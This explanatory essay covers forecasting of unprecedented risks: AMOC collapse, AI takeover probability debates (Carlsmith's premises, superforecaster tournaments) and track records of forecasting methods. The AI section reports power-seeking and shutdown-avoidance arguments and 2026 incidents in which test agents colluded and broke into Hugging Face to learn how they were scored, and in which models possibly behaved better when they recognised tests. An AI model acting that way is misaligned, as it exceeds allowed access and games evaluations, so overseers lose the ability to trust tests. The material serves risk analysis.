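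In 2019, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues used Cooke's method to weight and combine the judgments of 22 ice-sheet specialists. After adding estimates for other sources of sea-level rise, they estimated about a 5 percent chance of a rise of more than two metres by 2100 if the world warms by 5°C. The method makes it harder for a confident but poorly calibrated expert to dominate the result. But the test questions need known answers, and an expert who can estimate how much ice Greenland lost last year isn't necessarily good at predicting a collapse that nobody has seen.

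In 2022 David Armstrong McKay and colleagues reviewed more than 200 papers and used their own judgment to combine evidence from models, observations and ancient climates. They estimated thresholds of warming above preindustrial temperatures:

| Part of the climate system | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C | 0.8 to 3°C |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C | 1 to 3°C |
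| Sinking of water south of Greenland | 1.8°C | 1.1 to 3.8°C |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C | 2 to 6°C |
| AMOC | 4°C | 1.4 to 8°C |

The world is now about 1.5°C warmer than before industrialisation, so we may already have passed the threshold for the AMOC, or it may be so high that we never reach it. A single threshold may also be the wrong way to describe the risk. *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (2026) argues that the speed of warming matters, because the ocean may fail to adjust to a change that it could adjust to if it happened more slowly. In the models it considers, at projected rates of warming, the AMOC starts to collapse at about 2.5°C, which the world could reach around 2060, whereas the estimate of 4°C did not include a date.

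### The position in late 2026

The IPCC reported in 2021 that none of the latest models showed an abrupt collapse this century. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* notes that the IPCC had medium confidence in this finding, down from high confidence in earlier assessments.

Researchers still disagree about whether the AMOC has begun to weaken. *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) presents evidence that it has not. But van Westen and Dijkstra (2026), in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, found that the Gulf Stream has been moving north off the American coast, which they interpret as indirect evidence of weakening. In their simulation, the Gulf Stream jumped 219 kilometres north within two years, a few decades before the AMOC collapsed. MacGilchrist and colleagues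 describe past weakening as the most contentious question at the June workshop. The participants agreed that the roughly 20 years of direct measurements are too short a record to separate a human influence from natural swings.

They also disagreed about whether realistic warming can tip the AMOC. The AMOC can become very weak without passing a tipping point. *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulated up to 10°C of warming followed by cooling. The AMOC became weak enough to meet common definitions of collapse, but it weakened roughly in proportion to the warming and recovered promptly when the climate cooled. In Stommel's model, it would have stayed off. This is only one model, but it shows that the AMOC could collapse without the two stable states that the Ditlevsens' method assumes.

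Workshop participants broadly agreed that global warming will weaken the AMOC. Several physical mechanisms that can be tested separately support that forecast, and it doesn't depend on whether a tipping point exists. The theory also explains how weakening could cause further weakening, which is a good reason to take the risk of a shutdown seriously even though the IPCC's models showed none before 2100. But the theory doesn't provide a reliable date for a shutdown. A government could reasonably use this evidence to justify cutting emissions or paying for more ocean measurements, but it shouldn't base its plans on a collapse in 2065.

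## AI takeover: estimates for an event with no precedent

Forecasters of AI takeover have no tested theory comparable to the physics behind climate models, and the available reference classes give probabilities too far apart to settle the question. Many forecasters have therefore broken the event into steps and estimated the probability of each, or have asked a panel to estimate the overall probability.

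### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the best-known argument of this kind. Carlsmith wrote it while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS ("advanced, planning, strategically aware") systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people.

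His main reason for concern is that power is useful for almost any goal. If an AI system's goals differ from what its developers intended, it may have a reason to acquire money, computers or influence, and to stop people from switching it off. Such a system would actively resist attempts to contain it, unlike radioactive contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't act against the people doing the cleaning.

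Carlsmith divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
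| 4. Some seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. AI systems permanently take power from almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith found the third premise especially hard to judge. Developers choose systems that behave well in tests, but they don't directly control or understand the systems' goals, so a system could pass the tests and still have the wrong ones. But training a system not to seek power in visible ways might work well, and companies would fear lawsuits and public anger if they released something dangerous.

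If the third premise is true, Carlsmith expects the least careful companies to use risky systems and pressure the rest. His main reason for doubting the fourth premise is that smaller failures, or "warning shots", would probably come first and lead people to act. He gives the fifth only 40 percent because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from losing control of the world.

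The final figure is sensitive to small changes in the probabilities assigned to the premises. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises it to 12 percent, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8 percent. Few people could confidently say whether the third premise should get 40 or 50 percent. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every premise, the results ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and he admits that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. He would also add a percentage point or two for takeovers in which one of the premises is false, such as a takeover by a system that researchers built out of curiosity.

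In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. The first two premises have since become much harder to doubt, because AI companies now sell systems that plan and carry out long tasks and outperform the best humans at some of them. Setting the probability of each of these premises to 100 percent and leaving the others unchanged gives an overall estimate of 9.9 percent.

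### Whether multiplying many steps biases the answer

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. He gave each a 50 percent chance, which implies about a 2 percent chance of winning. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky points out in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that once Trump had passed four of the stages, the method still implied only a 25 percent chance, while prediction markets put it at 74 percent.

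Yudkowsky's main explanation is that people don't revise their beliefs enough when they imagine the earlier stages coming true. For example, a candidate who has survived four stages probably has some strength that will help with the fifth.

An estimate of the chance of AI takeover can be too low if it treats the steps toward takeover as independent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster thinks society is equally likely to be good or bad at controlling dangerous AI. Each of five steps toward takeover has a 20 percent chance of happening if society is good at this and an 80 percent chance if it is bad. The first step then has a 50 percent chance. If it happens, society is probably bad at controlling AI, so the chance of the second step is 68 percent. The chances of the remaining three, each assuming the earlier steps have happened, are 76, 79 and 80 percent. Multiplying all five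 gives 16 percent. A forecaster who used 50 percent for every step would get 3 percent.

Yudkowsky adds that people avoid giving very high probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost any event look unlikely by splitting it into enough stages and multiplying their probabilities. People may also overlook other routes to the same outcome.

His colleague Nate Soares made this charge against Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, arguing that anyone trying to sound reasonably uncertain will choose probabilities near one half. Multiplying six such probabilities gives about 1.6 percent and multiplying three gives 12.5 percent, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between the two, so Soares suspects that it mostly reflects the multi-step format. Soares's own rough figures for the six premises multiply to 69 percent.

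Carlsmith replied that some events do require many things to go a certain way. For example, nobody should give a high probability to being struck by lightning during a shark attack shortly after winning the lottery. In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he added that people can miss how much a claim requires when it isn't split into premises. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again gives about 5 percent. This is a weak check, because he already knew the result from six premises.

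Soares thinks a better test is to also break survival into steps. If humanity needed at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community, and these had probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, its chance of survival would be 22.5 percent. Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive without all three, as critics object to his own premises. Eli Lifland makes a related complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, that asking how the world might avoid a catastrophe makes the risk look lower than asking how it might reach a state where one is extremely unlikely.

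Arguments like Carlsmith's may also make the risk look too high. Added detail can make a story more convincing, as in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment on Poland, and Carlsmith shares some of this worry. His argument feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are usually wrong. He adds that most of the people he discusses it with are already concerned about AI.

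*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how listing many alternative routes to a catastrophe can also exaggerate its probability. Few people can tell a 3 percent chance from a 0.3 percent chance by intuition. If a forecaster gives each of twenty independent routes a 3 percent chance, the chance of at least one is 46 percent, but it is only 6 percent if each route's chance is really 0.3 percent.

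Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, so any bias in Carlsmith's result comes from the numbers he put in. The charge of bias seems strongest against his fifth premise. He told Soares that he had been thinking of revising it, because total loss of control is more likely in a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage.

### What superforecasters made of the premises

Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, asked some of them for their own probabilities. They answered separately, then debated as a team, and updated their answers in May 2023. Carlsmith reports the medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table adds Soares's figures and the products.

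| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 90% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 95% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | 95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% |
| Premises 1 to 3 together | 21% | 42% | 76.5% |
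| Premises 4 to 6 together | 25% | 0.5% | 90% |
| All six | 5% | 0.2% | 69% |

The superforecasters gave Carlsmith's first three premises twice the combined probability he did. But given those premises, they thought a catastrophe was about fifty times less likely than he did. Their low overall estimate therefore comes from confidence that people would contain the damage, not from doubt about AI progress or the difficulty of safety. Part of the gap is philosophical, since the sixth premise is about how bad a permanent loss of power would be. If the superforecasters had given that premise Carlsmith's 95 percent, their overall estimate would have been 0.5 percent.

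The superforecasters gave a 1 percent probability when asked directly whether all six premises are true, five times the product of their median estimates for the individual premises. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect the direct estimate to be higher. But the product of the medians needn't equal the median of the forecasters' own products, and some people may be reluctant to give any answer below 1 percent. The comparison doesn't show which figure is better.

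Carlsmith changed his estimate only a little in response. The superforecasters' written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on such long-range questions. But he accepted that he had to change it somewhat, because he would have become more confident if their figures had been higher than his.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held the largest of these exercises, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts alone and then in teams, and wrote out their reasons. Nobody can wait until 2100 to reward the winners, so FRI used a method called reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts. These are the median probabilities for AI:

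| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

These figures are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's, because his estimate includes AI takeovers that leave most people alive, while both rows here exclude them.

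Those who expected low risk argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, because millions of people live in remote places and AI systems would gain little by hunting them down. Their opponents replied that AI systems might strike first to avoid being shut down, or might use up resources that people need to survive.

The groups' disagreement was only partly about when advanced AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that researchers would build AGI by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 percent. The ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' fell from about nine to six.

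The experts may not have been typical of their field. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. Another quoted FRI's finding that 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

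Reciprocal scoring also has a weakness. Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower risk estimates. This might be a sign of good judgment, but the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

The wording of a question can also greatly change people's estimates. When FRI surveyed the general public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An FRI employee thought the effect would be smaller among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, and among experts, who mostly had views already. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could explain much of the gap between two panels.

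### Why the two sides stayed apart

Few people changed their minds during the tournament. One participant blamed the format, a slow exchange of written comments between mostly anonymous team members. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the more intensive approach that FRI tried next. In April and May 2023, FRI brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks the participants read, wrote and talked by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

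The concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Not all of this small movement was due to the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

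Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably didn't cause the disagreement. They also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates. For example, a sceptic might put the risk at 1 percent and give some warning sign a 20 percent chance of appearing. Their estimate would rise to 3.4 percent if the sign appeared and fall to 0.4 percent if it didn't. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The answer could be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two groups.

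The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both gave around a 90 percent chance that AI would exceed human thinking in most economically relevant areas by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance of severe harm from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the concerned group gave 40 percent. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

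Much of the dispute is therefore about speed, which the two sides judged using different reference classes. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the large animals that died out after humans arrived. After eight weeks of argument, the two sides still disagreed about which reference class to use. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps.

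Estimates have not converged since. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. This was his personal estimate, and he considered current models low-risk. His figure is over 300 times the tournament superforecasters' 0.03 percent for extinction by 2050, even though it covers a shorter period.

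### Whether such numbers should guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject both the reference classes and the theories that forecasters have proposed for extinction from AI. For example, some researchers have tried to predict when AGI will arrive by comparing computers with the brain, but these calculations don't address whether people would lose control of it.

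That leaves subjective estimates, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no realistic track record could show that a forecaster is good at judging tiny risks. They compare a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with one who is identical except that he never gives a probability below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, it would take about a trillion questions to tell the two apart reliably using the Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it would take about a hundred million. By the same reasoning, it would take only around ten thousand if every event had a probability below 1 percent, though that is still a lot of questions about rare events to wait on.

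Published estimates of the risk from AI may be too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score, a rule for grading forecasts, also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who said 0 percent about something that then happened, so an uncertain forecaster is safer choosing a high number.

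Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help whether the risk is high or negligible, rather than restrictions on AI development. They think a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't qualify.

One reader replied that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a forecast with no better reference class. Carlsmith argues more generally that people's actions often express "bets" about the future, even without an explicit forecast. Leaving AI development alone is one such bet. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. This is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't help estimate the size of the risk.

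Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is strongest where a decision depends on the exact figure, but some decisions don't. The tournament superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38 percent chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 is equivalent to about 30 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive today. One participant in the adversarial collaboration thought that a 1 percent chance of losing most of humanity called for the same response as a 25 percent chance. When FRI asked tournament participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent catastrophes, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share. Narayanan and Kapoor would distrust the 30 million figure, because multiplying an unsupported probability by an enormous loss can justify almost anything. But a test of AI systems that costs little and restricts nobody would be worth having even if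 the risk were a hundredth of what the superforecasters think.

Another reader raised a problem that affects high and low estimates equally. Astronomers can calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth if nobody intervenes, but AI has no such baseline, because the people who build it are also the ones trying to make it do what they want. A forecast of 1 percent could therefore mean that AI isn't very dangerous, or that it is very dangerous and people will work hard to control it. The three participants who lowered their estimates because policymakers were paying attention meant the second, so their lower figures would be a bad reason for policymakers to stop paying attention.

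In November 2026 Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan restated their position in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI". They now call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They think the speed of AI's effects will depend mostly on how quickly people and organisations change, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence. In Carlsmith's terms, this makes the risk depend mostly on how people respond, which is also where the superforecasters differed from him most.

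### What the incidents of 2026 add

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

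In a test by the UK AI Security Institute the same month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. The institute reported that no harm resulted. The institute also replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

These incidents bear most directly on Carlsmith's third and fourth premises. The agents at Hugging Face sought access nobody had intended them to have, because it was useful for a goal that had nothing to do with power. This is the pattern Carlsmith predicts. It also happened at a leading company that had reasons to prevent it. But both incidents happened during hacking tests, where the models were supposed to attack something, and there is no sign that either was an attempt to gain lasting control.

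A forecaster can use Bayes' theorem to see how much difference this might make. Suppose such incidents are three times as likely if Carlsmith's third premise is true as if it is false. His probability for that premise would then rise from 40 to 67 percent, and his original total from 5.1 to 8.6 percent. The factor of three is invented, and someone who thinks careless testing explains the incidents would choose a factor closer to one.

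Incidents can also lower the probabilities of the later premises, because Carlsmith expected warning shots to make people more careful. OpenAI itself called the break-in a "warning shot". Soares had predicted that society would waste any warnings. He thought it had done so with Covid-19, since governments had not even banned research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith pointed instead to the strong reactions to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Soares also doubted that there would be many warnings that did a trillion dollars of damage, because he thought an AI system capable of that could probably kill everyone. The incidents of 2026 were far too small to test his claim.

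The break-in is a precursor, as a stuck valve at a nuclear plant is, but forecasters have no equivalent of the NRC's model for scoring it. They would need the probability that agents that can break into one company could go on to take permanent control from humanity, which is Carlsmith's fifth premise. With no past cases to draw on, the superforecasters gave that premise 5 percent and Soares gave it 95 percent.

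Counting incidents doesn't help much either. The 700 agents that joined the attack were in contact with one another, so they are closer to one case than to 700. No incident so far has led to a takeover, but that is weak evidence about more capable systems, just as a thousand human infections with a poorly adapted bird flu are weak evidence about a better adapted one.

Good behaviour in tests may also become harder to interpret. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists as a precondition that some AI systems will be able to distinguish training from real use. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the UK institute's scenario, but their responses also described the scenario as a test more often. The improvement could mean that the newer models are safer, or that they behave better when they identify a situation as a test.

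## What the record shows about theory against base rates

Nobody can yet check a forecast of AI takeover, but researchers have compared theory with base rates on many questions that can be checked, such as the weather a week ahead, the cost of a railway and the number of flu cases in a region. Neither approach is more accurate on every question, and the pattern of results gives some guidance about when to trust each.

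### Political experts and building projects

Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Most questions offered three outcomes, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. Tetlock compared the experts with simple rules, such as predicting that every recent trend would continue, and the rules were more accurate than most of the experts. Extreme forecasts were especially poor. Outcomes that experts had called impossible, or nearly so, happened about 15 percent of the time.

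Experts who explained everything with one big idea made worse forecasts than those who combined several, and their worst forecasts were on long-range questions about their own specialities. This counts against trusting a favourite theory, but it is weak evidence against theory in general, because nobody had tested most of these ideas the way physicists test a law of motion.

Base rates have also done well on construction projects. In 2002 Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues reported that among 258 transport projects, railways had cost 45 percent more than planned on average, bridges and tunnels 34 percent more, and roads 20 percent more. Reference class forecasting corrects for this by adding the overrun of similar projects. In 2016 Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke used data from real projects to compare it with the usual methods, including computer simulation of a project's plan. Reference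 class forecasting gave the most accurate forecasts of both cost and duration.

Even a good reference class can give a figure that is much too low. In 2004 consultants applied Flyvbjerg's method to a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters expected it to cost £320 million, including an allowance for risks. The reference class gave a median estimate of £357 million and a one in five chance that the cost would exceed £400 million. The line that opened in 2014 cost £776 million. It followed a somewhat different route and prices had risen, so the comparison isn't exact, but the reference class seems to have corrected only a small part of the error.

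### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasting is the best-documented success for theory, although it began with a failure. In 1922 Lewis Fry Richardson published a forecast he had calculated by hand from the physics of air. He calculated that the pressure at a place in Germany would rise by 145 hectopascals in six hours, more than the difference between a deep storm and a clear day. The real pressure hardly changed. Richardson's equations were essentially sound, but small imbalances in his starting data caused the error.

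Physics-based models now beat the seasonal average for roughly the first ten days, and that range has grown by about a day per decade. They stop beating it after that because small errors in the starting data grow. If errors start at 1/32 of the normal variation in the weather and double every two days, after ten days they are as large as the variation itself, and the forecast is no better than the seasonal average. Halving the starting error would add only two days. Meteorologists think the limit for detailed forecasts is about two weeks, however good the models become.

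Models that learn from past weather, with no physics equations, have recently caught up. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading European physics-based model on about 90 percent of 1,380 measures. It had learned from four decades of global weather, which is a far richer record than any forecaster of catastrophes will have. (Meteorologists had also used a physics model to fill the gaps in that record.)

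A model's average accuracy on ordinary weather may not show how well it forecasts unprecedented events. In 2025 Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared the European physics-based model with GraphCast and several similar learned models on heat, cold and wind that broke the records in the training data. The physics-based model was consistently more accurate, and the learned models tended to predict values too close to the old records. This is some of the most direct evidence that forecasts of unprecedented events are better when based on tested theory than on past cases, although a heat record is usually only slightly hotter than the last one.

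### Epidemic models

Epidemiologists can forecast an outbreak with a mechanistic model of how infections spread, or with a statistical model that only continues the pattern in the data. In the 2015 Ebola forecasting challenge, organisers invented four outbreaks, so they knew the right answers, and released the data in stages. Cécile Viboud and colleagues found no relationship between the complexity of the eight models and their accuracy. The best forecasts for the next few weeks came from models with few parameters, fitted only to recent data. Every model did badly on an uncontrolled outbreak with unreliable case reports, which is probably most like the start of a real disaster.

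Two larger comparisons used real epidemics. Nicholas Reich and colleagues examined 22 models of American flu over seven seasons. More than half consistently beat the historical average when forecasting one to three weeks ahead. Statistical models scored the same as mechanistic ones or slightly higher, but the difference was too small to matter in practice. For deaths from Covid-19 in the United States, Estee Cramer and colleagues found that two thirds of the models beat a simple forecast of no change. The error 20 weeks ahead was three to five times as large as the error one week ahead. Forecasts of cases were worse and often missed turning points in the epidemic.

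A mechanistic model can estimate what would happen if people behaved differently, which a statistical one can't. This also makes it hard to score. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention calculated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 1.4 million Ebola cases by the following January if nothing changed. The whole West African epidemic ended with about 28,600 reported cases. Governments and aid agencies had greatly expanded their response, and villagers had changed how they buried the dead, so the gap includes both the model's error and the effect of those changes.

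### The ozone hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. These gases are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules because the reactions regenerate it. Nobody had observed any such loss, so a forecaster who relied on past measurements would have predicted no change in the ozone layer.

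Estimates of ozone loss changed as chemists remeasured the reactions. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss at about 7 percent in 1976, about 16 percent in 1979, 5 to 9 percent in 1982, and 2 to 4 percent in 1984. All four estimates were of a gradual, worldwide thinning over many decades.

In May 1985, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third in about ten years. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but software had flagged them as probable errors.

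The models included only reactions between gases, which leave most of the chlorine in two compounds that don't attack ozone. But in the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter, thin clouds form in the stratosphere, and the two compounds react with each other on the surface of the cloud particles and release chlorine gas. When sunlight returns in spring, it splits the gas into atoms, which destroy most of the ozone at those heights within weeks. Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed this explanation in 1986, and aircraft measurements the next year supported it.

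The theory was right about the cause and direction of the loss but badly wrong about its place, speed and size. Chemists had tested each of the model's reactions in the laboratory, but those tests could not reveal a reaction that the model left out. The shrinking estimates of the early 1980s were falsely reassuring for the same reason. Even so, the theory was a much better guide to action than the record. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole.

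### Checking the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has begun to score the tournament in which superforecasters gave AI a far lower chance of causing extinction than experts did. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of them were about AI systems' scores on tests. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

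| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups badly underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The four outcomes are not independent, because rapid progress in language models lies behind all of them. If they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts', which would favour the experts by 65 to 1. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by a little under 4 to 1, which is closer to what all four together can support.

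But both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy considerably. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. FRI explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts no change would also score very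 well on catastrophes until one occurred.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also hoped to learn whose views on extinction to trust. It found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risks. Thirty-eight questions measure one person's skill only roughly, so the study could have missed a weak correlation. The risk estimates may also reflect temperament as much as knowledge of a subject. FRI reported in its original announcement that people who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons.

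### Later results on AI progress

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an earlier contest, run by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt in 2021, in which professional forecasters also underestimated AI progress. They expected the best score on the MATH benchmark a year later to be about 13 percent, but it was 50 percent. Their forecasts were too low again in his next contest, and AI experts' forecasts were even lower, so experts aren't always more accurate than professional forecasters.

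More recent forecasts have missed in the same direction. In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task, measured in human expert time, AI could complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. Within three weeks a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

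The largest surprise came in mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions, until about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them in September 2026. That summer, top forecasters had still put the chance of AI solving one in 2026 at 5 percent, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). Alexander adds that AI forecasters, which now equal the best humans on ordinary questions, have also underestimated AI progress.

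The 421 people scored in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* did much better. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for a test of very hard mathematics was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. On a set of open-ended machine learning problems, they forecast 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Their forecasts were 7 points too high on one test of programming and 20 points too low on a test of hacking. They expected three AI companies to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and it was $30.4 billion. Those who expected human-level AI before 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so here too short-run accuracy does little to settle the long-run dispute.

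A detailed causal story about AI can also predict faster progress than occurs. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI systems that speed up AI research until they far exceed human ability. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who worked on the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace it described. They later raised this estimate to about 75 percent. Forecasters who assumed little change were much further off.

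Todd traces his errors to a choice between two trends. AI progress sped up in 2024, and he set many of his early forecasts halfway between the old pace and the new one, but the new pace lasted. Extrapolating a trend is usually a good method. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) notes that progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been very regular even though individual breakthroughs are unpredictable. But when a trend has just changed, the record can't show which pace will continue, so the forecaster needs a theory of why it changed.

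### Why rare events are hard to score

All these comparisons use events that happen often enough to count. Suppose one forecaster gives each of many unlikely events a 1 percent chance, another gives each 0.1 percent, and the first is right. Whenever an event happens, the evidence shifts by a factor of 10 toward the first forecaster. Whenever one doesn't, it shifts by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, toward the second. To find the average shift per question, multiply the logarithm of each factor by how often it applies:

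0.01 × ln(10) − 0.99 × ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 0.0141.

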